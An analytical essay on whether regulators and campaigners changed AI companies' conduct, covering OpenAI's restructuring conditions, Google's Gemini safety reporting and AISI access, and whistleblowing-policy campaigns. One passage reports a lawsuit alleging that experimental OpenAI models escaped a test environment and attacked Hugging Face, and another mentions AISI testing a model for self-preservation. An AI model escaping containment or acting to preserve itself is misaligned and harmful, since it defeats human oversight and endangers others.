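The effect of charity law is hard to separate from that of the officials who enforce it. The same law applied in December 2024, when OpenAI's board and its advisers thought the original plan acceptable, but enforcement became more likely afterwards. Tax law is a weaker explanation for the change of plan. The April petition argued that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status, but Bonta's office regarded that as a matter for the IRS, and its agreement with OpenAI has no terms on tax.

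There is a strong case for crediting the attorneys general with the change, because they had the legal power to stop the deal, they used that power before the change, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Without them, OpenAI might still have given its nonprofit some special votes to keep Musk out, but it very probably would not have accepted outside supervision of how the nonprofit used those votes.

### What OpenAI's own explanation is worth

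OpenAI's statement of 5 May 2025 attributes the decision to "hearing from civic leaders" and to talks with both attorneys general. The term "civic leaders" is ambiguous. In its reply to the petition, OpenAI used it both for the petitioners and for people it said shared its vision, whose advice it sought through a commission it had appointed in April. The commission's members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of a large Californian health foundation. Campaigners could read the statement as an admission that their letters had worked, but only if "civic leaders" includes the petitioners.

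The rest of the reply was hostile to the petition. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it rested on "serious misconceptions" and echoed competitors who stood to gain from the company's downfall. They called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct when they wrote the letter on 15 May, but the petitioners had complained in April about the December plan, under which a different company would run and control the business. Someone who read only the lawyers' letter would conclude that OpenAI had never made a concession.

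The credit to the attorneys general is also weaker evidence than it looks. On 5 May OpenAI still needed both offices not to oppose the deal, so it would have thanked them whether or not they had influenced its decisions. In October, once the deal was complete, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made "several changes as a result of those discussions". This is somewhat stronger evidence because it explicitly claims causation and the company had less to gain from flattery by then, although both offices would go on supervising it.

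Jennings's office gives the same account, stating that OpenAI changed the plan "after engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. This statement is also self-interested, since elected officials like to take credit for such changes. OpenAI and the attorneys general had different interests, but both were happy for the attorneys general to look influential, so their matching accounts are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be. The October agreement is better evidence because in it OpenAI accepted specific duties that the December plan had not mentioned.

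### How much OpenAI conceded

Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the December plan and the outcome in November 2025. The group had campaigned against the plan, but it acknowledges improvements as well as losses. Readers can check much of the comparison against the signed documents.

| | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board | The new company's board | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and has approval rights over safety and security |
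| Mission against profit | Mission first | A balance between them | Mission only, on safety and security; otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares; no profits above caps |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
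| Oversight by attorneys general | Over the whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none over the business | Over the nonprofit's powers and the agreed conditions |

The concession was large compared with OpenAI's December plan, which would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder with a charity programme. Instead, the nonprofit ended up with the power to choose the directors and stop the release of a model. It still lost a good deal compared with the structure OpenAI already had. The December plan is the better baseline for measuring what the pressure achieved, because it is the best available guide to what OpenAI would have done if left alone. The earlier structure is the baseline for judging whether the public is better off than before OpenAI started restructuring.

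The rise in the value of the nonprofit's stake overstates what it gained from better terms. The stake went from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, but OpenAI's total value had also risen, to about $500 billion. At that value, the earlier range of 9% to 19% would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the improved terms account for between $35 billion and $85 billion of the $100 billion increase. This estimate assumes that the press reports described a settled offer and not an opening bid. The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the caps. Nobody outside the company can estimate what that claim was worth, because OpenAI hasn't published the details. The nonprofit has a right to more shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit, which has the power to delay risky models, a financial reason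 not to do so.

The safety conditions were more specific than anything in the May announcement. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, and must pay for experts to advise him on the change. Senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone, so these promises have legal force, unlike OpenAI's voluntary ones.

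Some of these conditions preserved what OpenAI already had. The committee's authority came from a September 2024 board resolution, and the agreement describes its right of approval as "consistent with current practice". Keeping that right counts as a concession relative to the December plan, which gave the nonprofit no part in safety decisions, but it didn't require the company to do anything new.

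According to OpenAI's reply, the petitioners asked Bonta to block the restructuring, have the charitable assets properly valued, and distribute them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. He did none of this, apart from accepting, based on information from OpenAI, that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. The concession met little of the petitioners' main demand but most of the open letter's, which was that the nonprofit should keep control.

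### Control kept or control hollowed out

Supporters of the deal pointed to the legal powers. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was "thrilled" that a nonprofit acting in the public's interest would remain in control (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Taylor claimed that no other company in the industry had governance so focused on its mission. Their case is good on paper, because an ordinary company's shareholders appoint its directors, whereas here the nonprofit appoints them with about a quarter of the shares.

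Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, so his claim is not quite true, but employees and investors forced Altman's return within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Piedmont Exedra reported that one of those directors, Tasha McCauley, testified in Musk's lawsuit about growing doubts that the board had meaningful oversight of the company. Her testimony supports Weissman's doubts about control in practice. It also means that the old structure, which critics measure OpenAI's losses against, was weaker than its legal documents suggested.

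The critics' best point is that in October 2025 the two boards had the same members, with one exception. A director who sits on both must supervise decisions that he or she helped to make, and owes a duty to humanity on one board and to both humanity and shareholders on the other. The agreement requires annual training on these duties, but training doesn't remove the conflict. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds its special shares, which its board may give up.

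Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accused the attorneys general of trying to "sanitize" unlawful conduct through a "hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). It is hard to call the deal hasty when the review lasted more than a year and Delaware hired its own lawyers and an investment bank for it.

Both sides are describing the same documents, under which the nonprofit kept powers that could stop a dangerous release but gave them to people with strong reasons not to use them. Whether the nonprofit has real control depends on what those people do when safety would cost OpenAI a lot of money. The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to publish the committee's decisions, so outsiders may not find out whether the committee has ever delayed a model.

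### The conditions a year later

Not For Private Gain rated most of the 20 commitments as met or presumed met in September 2026. Its list still showed the second nonprofit-only director as missing, but that is now out of date because OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published on the agreement's first anniversary, accepts that his appointment satisfies the condition. It notes that only two of the nonprofit's eleven directors are now independent of the company's board, and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements but not the intent.

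The deadline explains why OpenAI appointed someone by late October, but not why it chose a safety researcher. The *Report Card* suggests that the choice was public relations, because the appointment followed an uproar over a security incident that July. The attorneys general may have been responsible for the seat, and the uproar for the choice of person.

The new arrangements faced a severe test when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In November 2026 California sued both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that agents were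 escaping. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes Bonta's charge that OpenAI had "endangered the public". No court has yet tested these allegations.

The safety committee's responsibilities cover the development of models as well as their release, so they included the testing at issue. If the allegations are true, the committee either didn't know about the warning signs or didn't act on them effectively, which would support the view that it has little power in practice. A single failure can't prove that, because even good oversight doesn't prevent every accident. The lawsuit also shows that Bonta kept his other powers when he made the deal. He sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which he could have done without any agreement, so the lawsuit can't be counted as a result of the October conditions.

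OpenAI's planned public listing will test the conditions again. In June 2026, days after the company filed confidentially for the listing, 42 state attorneys general began investigating its user safety, data practices and protection of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Bracy has also asked the federal securities regulator to get involved, because the special shares would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even after selling its whole financial stake. Bracy sees this as a problem for investors, but it could help the mission outlast the listing, provided that the Foundation's directors act independently.

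As of December 2026, the nonprofit still held the formal powers it received in the restructuring, and OpenAI had met the one condition with a clear deadline. There is much less evidence that those powers have changed any safety decision.

### The UK review of ten developers

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no single deal to block, so it instead spent almost two years asking companies to explain how they use personal data. Its starting point is unusually well documented. After a consultation with more than 200 responses, Almond (2024), an executive director at the ICO, reported "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, in *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*. Almond called on developers to give people accessible and specific information.

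On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The regulator wanted companies that train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis for doing so, tell people about it clearly, let them exercise their legal rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce the risks (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

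The two changes with the most public detail are modest. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple promised to add details about its purposes, safety measures and data filters to its privacy documents, including the assessment that justifies using the data without consent. Both examples come from Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. On the four-step scale of concessions, Anthropic's change counts as a changed text, while Apple's was still a statement. Neither company had to remove anyone's data from a model. The ICO conceded that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with the law, and said it had raised this with the government.

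News coverage made the result sound bigger. Burt's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* (2026) ran under a headline about companies agreeing to "abide by data protection laws", which they already had to do. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) presented the improvements as already secured, although some were only promises. Both reports appeared a day after the ICO's announcement, and an analyst should count all three as one piece of evidence.

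The ICO's record still makes attribution easier than it is for most campaigns. It gives the complaint, the date, the demands and the names of the companies, so an analyst can compare a privacy policy from before December 2024 with the current one and check whether the new passages answer the regulator's demands. The ICO also dealt with the companies directly, so it can know things that outside protesters can't about how a demand led to a change. It says it is monitoring the companies' promises, which should make it possible to find out later which ones they kept.

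None of this shows what the ten companies would have done without the ICO. Every company on the list made or promised a change, so there are no failures to compare with the successes. X and xAI, the obvious comparisons, are missing because the ICO was already formally investigating them over their Grok chatbot. They faced more pressure than the others, so their behaviour doesn't show what companies would do if left alone. Large companies also revise their privacy policies often, and regulators have an interest in presenting routine updates as results.

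European law is the main rival explanation. Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, writes in *Mind the gap* that British and EU expectations for AI developers broadly align, and a company that has to explain its training data to people in France can offer the same text in Britain at little extra cost. But Jameson also finds differences in the documentation the two regimes expect and in how they treat especially sensitive data, such as health records. Those differences could help test the ICO's influence, because a new passage that meets a demand made only in Britain would be hard to explain without the ICO. A passage that satisfies both regimes could be a response to either.

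## Changes that came weeks or months after a campaign

Campaigners with no legal power over a company rarely get written conditions like those the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI. Usually they can only show that the company changed some weeks or months after they complained. Google's safety reports on its Gemini models are a good test of what that sequence can prove, because most of the complaints, replies and documents have dates.

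### The April model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing anything about its safety tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the first article in Fortune's coverage, said that Google had apparently broken several promises. The dates below come from that coverage, PauseAI's timeline and TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
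|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google lets anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro free of charge |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, tells TechCrunch that the model has no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune publishes its critical article |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
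| 28 April | 34 | Google replaces it with a 17-page version that mentions outside testers but does not name them |
| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 30 June | 97 | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind's London office |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI UK publishes a letter from 60 British lawmakers |

Neither the protest nor the letter can have caused the April card, because Google published it 75 days before the protest. The protest is also a poor explanation for the longer report in June. PauseAI announced the protest in advance, so Google may have known it was coming, but the company had already said in April that it would publish a fuller report with the final version of the model.

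Given this sequence, the two main explanations for the April card are journalists' questions and a plan Google already had. Doshi's account at least partly supports the second. She said that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish a card at the production launch. But the card came out while Google was still calling the model a preview, so either the company published it early or the schedule Doshi described was less strict than it sounded. According to PauseAI's timeline, the preview version became available on the same day as the card, which suggests that Google tied the card to that version. Press questions may have led Google to publish the card a few weeks sooner, but it would probably have published one anyway.

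The 28 April version is a better candidate for press influence. The first card had six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as whether testers could trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. Eleven days later Google added results on dangerous abilities, along with its first mention of outside testers, a subject Fortune had already asked about. Google had told Fortune to expect a more complete safety report "once per model family", so its announced schedule doesn't explain an update in April.

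Google may simply have finished the tests late, as Bankston suspected. The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that tests on the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made the company confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm. This suggests Google relied partly on the older model's results when it released the new one. If so, it may have published the update once the new results were ready, regardless of the criticism. In the new tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks but stayed below the critical level. By then Google had already offered the model to hundreds of millions of users.

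### What Google disclosed in August

PauseAI UK's (2025) letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, made the same three demands as the June protest. The group's members had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. Signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who compared Google to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

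The best evidence that the letter achieved something is that Google changed its answer to a question about outside testing. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, and Google did not tell them. In August, a spokesperson told TIME that Google had shared the model with the UK's AISI, although only after its release, and with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This met part of the demand to name the testers.

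The main change by late August was that 60 lawmakers were about to accuse Google of breaking its word. Google may instead have found the information less sensitive once the model was five months old, but its technical reports between April and June had also left out the names. TIME had the letter exclusively before publication, so the letter and the reporter's questions reached Google as parts of one story, and there is no good way to divide the credit between them.

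The three companies that Google named in August also appear in its November launch post for Gemini 3. Google had told TIME that it had already shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with them, so its concession was disclosure, a smaller change than bringing in new testers.

### Whether the letter won early access

PauseAI UK's more ambitious suggestion is that the letter may have helped AISI get earlier access to Gemini models. AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, but received Gemini 3 Pro before its release, a couple of months after the letter. The group has not claimed that the letter caused the change.

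We can infer little from the length of the gap, because Google could not give early access to a new flagship model until it had one, and Gemini 3 Pro was the first real opportunity after the letter. The delay is therefore not evidence against the letter's influence. But this is only one case, and Google may have acted for other reasons.

Google's earlier practice matters more. Nolan and Kahn reported that the company had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini. In December 2025, Isaac and Larter wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. Neither account specifies whether the testing came before or after release. If it usually came before, Google lapsed with Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned to its normal practice with Gemini 3 Pro. If it usually came after, early access to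 Gemini 3 Pro was a new practice that needs an explanation.

The probability that the letter was responsible depends heavily on how likely Google already was to give early access. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the letter had a 25% chance of persuading Google if the company would otherwise have refused. If there was already an 80% chance that Google would give early access, the letter raised it to 85%, and the probability that the letter was responsible is 5/85, or about 6%. If the chance without the letter was only 10%, the letter raised it to 32.5%, and the probability that it was responsible is about 69%. Google could probably resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the dates on which AISI received each earlier model.

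PauseAI UK's choice of target makes the lower figure more plausible. The group's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that it focused on Google because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A company with a large British office and a long relationship with AISI is more likely than most to give the institute early access even if no campaigners ask for it.

There are other rival explanations:

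- **The research agreement.** Isaac and Larter announced a wider partnership with AISI on 11 December 2025, which included sharing Google's proprietary models and data. The two sides were probably negotiating while Google prepared Gemini 3, and it would have been awkward to withhold the model from a new partner. The letter could have helped to bring about the agreement too, but nothing public links them.
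- **The Californian law.** SB 53 did not require access for AISI, but its reporting duty gave Google a reason to have some creditable outside testing to describe by January 2026.
- **Google's own rules.** Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its safety framework on 22 September 2025, 24 days after the letter. Work on a document like that almost certainly began before the letter, so the revision is more likely to be a separate cause of better reporting than a result of the campaign.

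An agreement between Google and AISI on early access to Gemini 3 Pro, dated before PauseAI UK began its campaign, would rule out the letter as the cause. Records of early access to Gemini 1.5 or 2.0 would weaken the claim that the letter worked, but wouldn't disprove it. Proof that AISI had asked for early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google had refused would strengthen the claim considerably, because something must then have changed Google's mind. Direct evidence, such as an internal memo citing the letter, would be stronger still.

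Some companies already publish part of what such a check requires. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that AISI got access to an early version of one Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and tested, among other things, whether it tried to preserve itself. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions only that outside testers used a similar, earlier version, which is consistent with testing before release but gives no date.

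In January 2026, a written parliamentary question took it as fact that Google had given AISI early access and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A full answer would have shown whether companies that received no such letter also gave early access.

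The letter may well have contributed to AISI's early access to the model, since it drew attention to the late access in the spring and gave AISI's supporters in Parliament something to cite. But the public evidence doesn't show that Google would otherwise have kept the model from AISI until after release. PauseAI UK has a stronger case for credit for the August disclosure, which its own review of the year mentions only as something TIME established.

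### Whether Google broke its promise

Campaigners argued that Google had broken the Seoul commitments, but not everyone who worries about AI safety agreed. Soon after TIME's article, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, pointed out that neither the promise to "publicly report" on a model's abilities nor the similar promise to the White House has a deadline. He thought Google might have broken the promise to assess risks before deployment, but that this depended on how one reads the promise and on facts he did not have to hand. He also ranked Google among the top three AI companies for publishing test results, well ahead of Meta and xAI.

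His deeper objection was to the demand itself. He thought most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, so public release is a poor time to insist on a report. The discussion also raised the practical worry that a release-day deadline could lead companies to rush their tests and make safety staff work on the wrong things. Someone who accepts these arguments would consider a card published a month after release adequate, and would see less value in the campaign's demand.

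The replies conceded part of the literal point. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the background document to the letter, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. It alleges an explicit violation only over Google's silence on whether governments had tested the model. Others argued that people naturally take a promise to inform the public to mean informing them in time, and that a company which meant "within two months" should have written that. One defender of the letter added that the late report mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

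Stein-Perlman came to think that Google had, on balance, not fully complied, though he doubted that these commitments mattered much. On compliance, his reading of the text is probably right. The case against Google is fairly strong on outside testers up to August, when Google gave TIME an explanation. It is weaker on early access for AISI, because the commitments refer to outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to companies' home governments, and as Nolan and Kahn note, Google's is the United States government.

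The dispute affects how to describe the August disclosure. If Google already owed the public the names of government testers, the letter won the late delivery of something promised rather than a new concession. The cause could be the same in either case, but getting a company to keep a promise may be easier than getting it to make a new one, so success at the first is a poor guide to the chances of the second.

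### The Deep Think update

By November 2025 Google was publishing a safety report along with its new flagship model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more information than earlier cards. The company said this was to meet developers' needs and did not mention its critics. In a separate report on severe risks, Google said it would carry out a further risk assessment if an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

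That rule was tested three months later, on 12 February 2026, when Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher recounts that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google said further safety tests had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

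Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, and that the public had used it for seven days without a report. This is plausible and, if true, makes Google's first reply look worse. The jump in the score is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares Deep Think, which reasons for longer, with the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, an increase that large is hard to reconcile with the view that nothing material had changed, and Google's second reply gave a conclusion without results. California's reporting law had also taken effect by then, so whether a model was new had become a legal question.

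Google published a model card within a week of The Midas Project asking about a missing report. The card accompanied a new release, as Gemini 3 Pro's had, and Google is very unlikely to have built and launched that model in response to two emails. The short interval therefore doesn't show that the questions succeeded faster than the lawmakers' letter. The only concession they clearly won was the statement that further tests existed.

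### The American hold on British testing

In September 2026 the White House pressed AI companies to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) less access. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which relays Politico's report of 24 September. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

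By the definition used here, Anthropic's decision was a concession to outside pressure, although safety campaigners would have hated it. It is also much easier to explain than Google's early access for AISI, because a named office made a specific request, the company withheld a specific model, and its announcement referred to working with the American government on wider access. British officials, who had no legal right to the model, lost access that companies had given voluntarily.

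On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the short-lived hold. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Narayan, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). This is plausible, since Britain had an obvious interest and direct contact with the people who made the decision. But the explanation also relies on the order of events, and the British government had good reason to favour it. The American officials might instead have finished their own tests, although their talk of a general policy makes it less likely that the hold simply expired. The administration was also becoming stricter with developers. Two days before the Telegraph's report, its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

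It is unclear whether the hold applied to Google. Stan's report names only OpenAI and Anthropic, while Butcher includes Google DeepMind among the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. This matters because Google gave its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to a limited group on 30 September, during the hold, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. If AISI received that model late or not at all, the cause may have been a request from Washington rather than a return to Google's practice of spring 2025.

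Google's public reporting had grown a great deal by October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six or eight pages and did not mention outside testers. Campaigners asked for changes of this kind, but their influence on the 2026 report is much harder to trace than their influence on what Google told TIME, because the report came eighteen months after the card, and in that time two new American laws were passed and models became far more capable.

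## One demand put to several companies

When outsiders make the same demand of several companies, or of some companies and not others, the other companies' behavior gives some idea of what a company would have done without the pressure. This comparison isn't possible for the British lawmakers' letter to Google, because nobody outside can check whether the companies that got no letter treated AISI differently from Google.

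### Subtracting the general trend

The usual calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, takes the change among companies under pressure and subtracts the change among similar companies that campaigners left alone. In an invented example, campaigners press three of six companies to publish more about safety, and an analyst counts how many of ten items each company discloses.

| | Average before the campaign | Average a year later | Change |
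|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies under pressure | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Three companies left alone | 4 | 6 | +2 |

The estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 items. Looking only at the companies under pressure would give 4, and comparing the two groups only at the end would give 1. The groups can start from different levels, because the subtraction removes any fixed difference between them. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have risen by the same amount without the campaign.

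It also assumes that pressure on one company doesn't affect the others, which is rarely true in AI. If the second group copied one of its two added items from the first, the underlying trend was only 1, and the campaign's effect on its targets was 3. The error can also go the other way if companies relax while their rivals are being criticized.

Six companies are also too few for their individual quirks to average out. If a new chief executive at one of the targets published three extra items for personal reasons, the average for that group would rise by 1, half the estimated effect. An analyst could add companies from other industries, but they would be worse comparisons. With so few companies, the method is better at ruling out simple explanations than at measuring an effect. For example, if a law covers five companies and only two act, the law can't be the whole explanation.

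### The campaign for published whistleblowing policies

In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) called on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral to publish the rules under which staff can report wrongdoing or danger. More than 30 organisations and experts backed the call. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out two levels of openness. Level 1 is publishing the policy itself, including whom it protects and how the company investigates a report. Level 2 is publishing evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints.

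Only OpenAI had already published its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It did so after the scandal over its exit agreements and a second dispute that July, when insiders complained that its confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied this, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

Anthropic followed in December 2025, more than four months after the campaign began. Its document covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and leaves other misconduct to policies it had not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reported that four of the six companies had still not published their policies.

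On 12 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a revised Raising Concerns Policy without giving a reason. AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leaders. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated the new version the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company had responded with a cease-and-desist letter, although AIWI had offered to help it both before and after the launch. Koch would not name the company while he was still trying to work with it. Without the name, nobody can tell whether the campaign made the company less willing to publish or whether it was never going to publish anyway.

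No other company had published by 3 June 2026, the cut-off date for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Probably covered by SB 53's main duties | Signed the EU code's safety chapter | Public policy in July 2025 | Public policy in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, revised |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework |
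| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Probably not | Yes | No | No |

In a Future of Life Institute survey for the winter 2025 index, Google answered that its whistleblowing policy was public, citing its code of conduct and "several internal policies". The code tells employees where to take a concern and promises no retaliation. But outsiders can't read the internal policies, so AIWI and the institute both count Google's policy as unpublished.

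Publication is also a poor guide to how well a company protects its staff. The institute gives credit for private survey answers as well as public documents, and it scored Google's arrangements at 5.6 out of 10, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. It gave all six companies zero for measuring how well these arrangements work, though Anthropic has promised to monitor its own. The demand for Level 2 had therefore won very little. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued in October 2026 that the latest firings at OpenAI, which had had a public policy for two years, showed the risks of self-policing.

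### Whether the law or the campaign moved them

The order of events is weak evidence that the campaign worked. None of the other five companies published in the about nine months between OpenAI's first publication and AIWI's launch, and one did in the ten months after the launch. A company that was going to publish at some random point in the whole period anyway had about an even chance of doing so after the launch. The timing therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which would raise the probability that the campaign caused the publication from, say, 25% to 40%. Even this probably overstates the case for AIWI, because California's SB 53 also arrived in the second period.

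SB 53 is the strongest rival explanation. From 1 January 2026, it required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk and to send monthly updates to anyone who used it. Anthropic published about two weeks before that date, and OpenAI announced its revision 11 days after. With the new legal duty so close, Anthropic was under at least some regulatory pressure, although AIWI praised it for acting "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure".

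However, SB 53 requires companies to have a channel, not to publish the policy behind it. The law probably covered five of the six companies, and three of those five published nothing, so the law alone can't explain who published. The same reasoning counts against the campaign as an explanation, since AIWI pressed all six companies and only one of them published for the first time.

Anthropic and Google are the most useful pair to compare. Both were targets of the campaign, both came under the law, and both had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had also called on both to publish. The institute was one of AIWI's supporters, so this was not an entirely separate source of pressure. Only Anthropic published. Since Google faced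 the same pressure, something about Anthropic itself must partly explain its decision. Anthropic had openly supported SB 53 and benefits from a reputation for caution, whereas employees who went public had already embarrassed both Google and Meta.

The documents' content is more informative than their dates. Meta told the institute that it was preparing a channel for staff to report catastrophic risks that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta was very probably preparing the channel because of the law.

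The other two companies went further than the law in places. Anthropic's policy seems to let research partners use its channel, whereas late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of people the law protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). OpenAI had said in the institute's survey that its policy set no deadlines for handling reports. By June 2026 the institute was giving it full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months. Those limits match the EU's whistleblowing directive rather than SB 53. OpenAI may have adopted them because of AIWI's feedback, or because the directive already applies to larger employers in Europe. AIWI published its feedback in full, so an analyst could look for a change that AIWI had requested and that no law or index called for.

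OpenAI may also have been responding to Anthropic. The Information, a technology news site, presented the revision as OpenAI outdoing its competitor, and suggested that other companies could now feel pressure to follow. If Anthropic's decision did influence OpenAI's, OpenAI can't serve as a comparison for Anthropic. If AIWI also helped to persuade Anthropic, it deserves some indirect credit for OpenAI's revision, and simply subtracting one company's result from the other's would miss that credit.

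Anthropic told the institute in the winter survey that it expected to "share more publicly in the near future". This confirms that it had a plan before it published, but AIWI had already been campaigning for months. A plan from before July 2025 would be much better evidence that the campaign was unnecessary. Anthropic might also eventually have published without being asked, since openness about whistleblowing is fairly common among established companies. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

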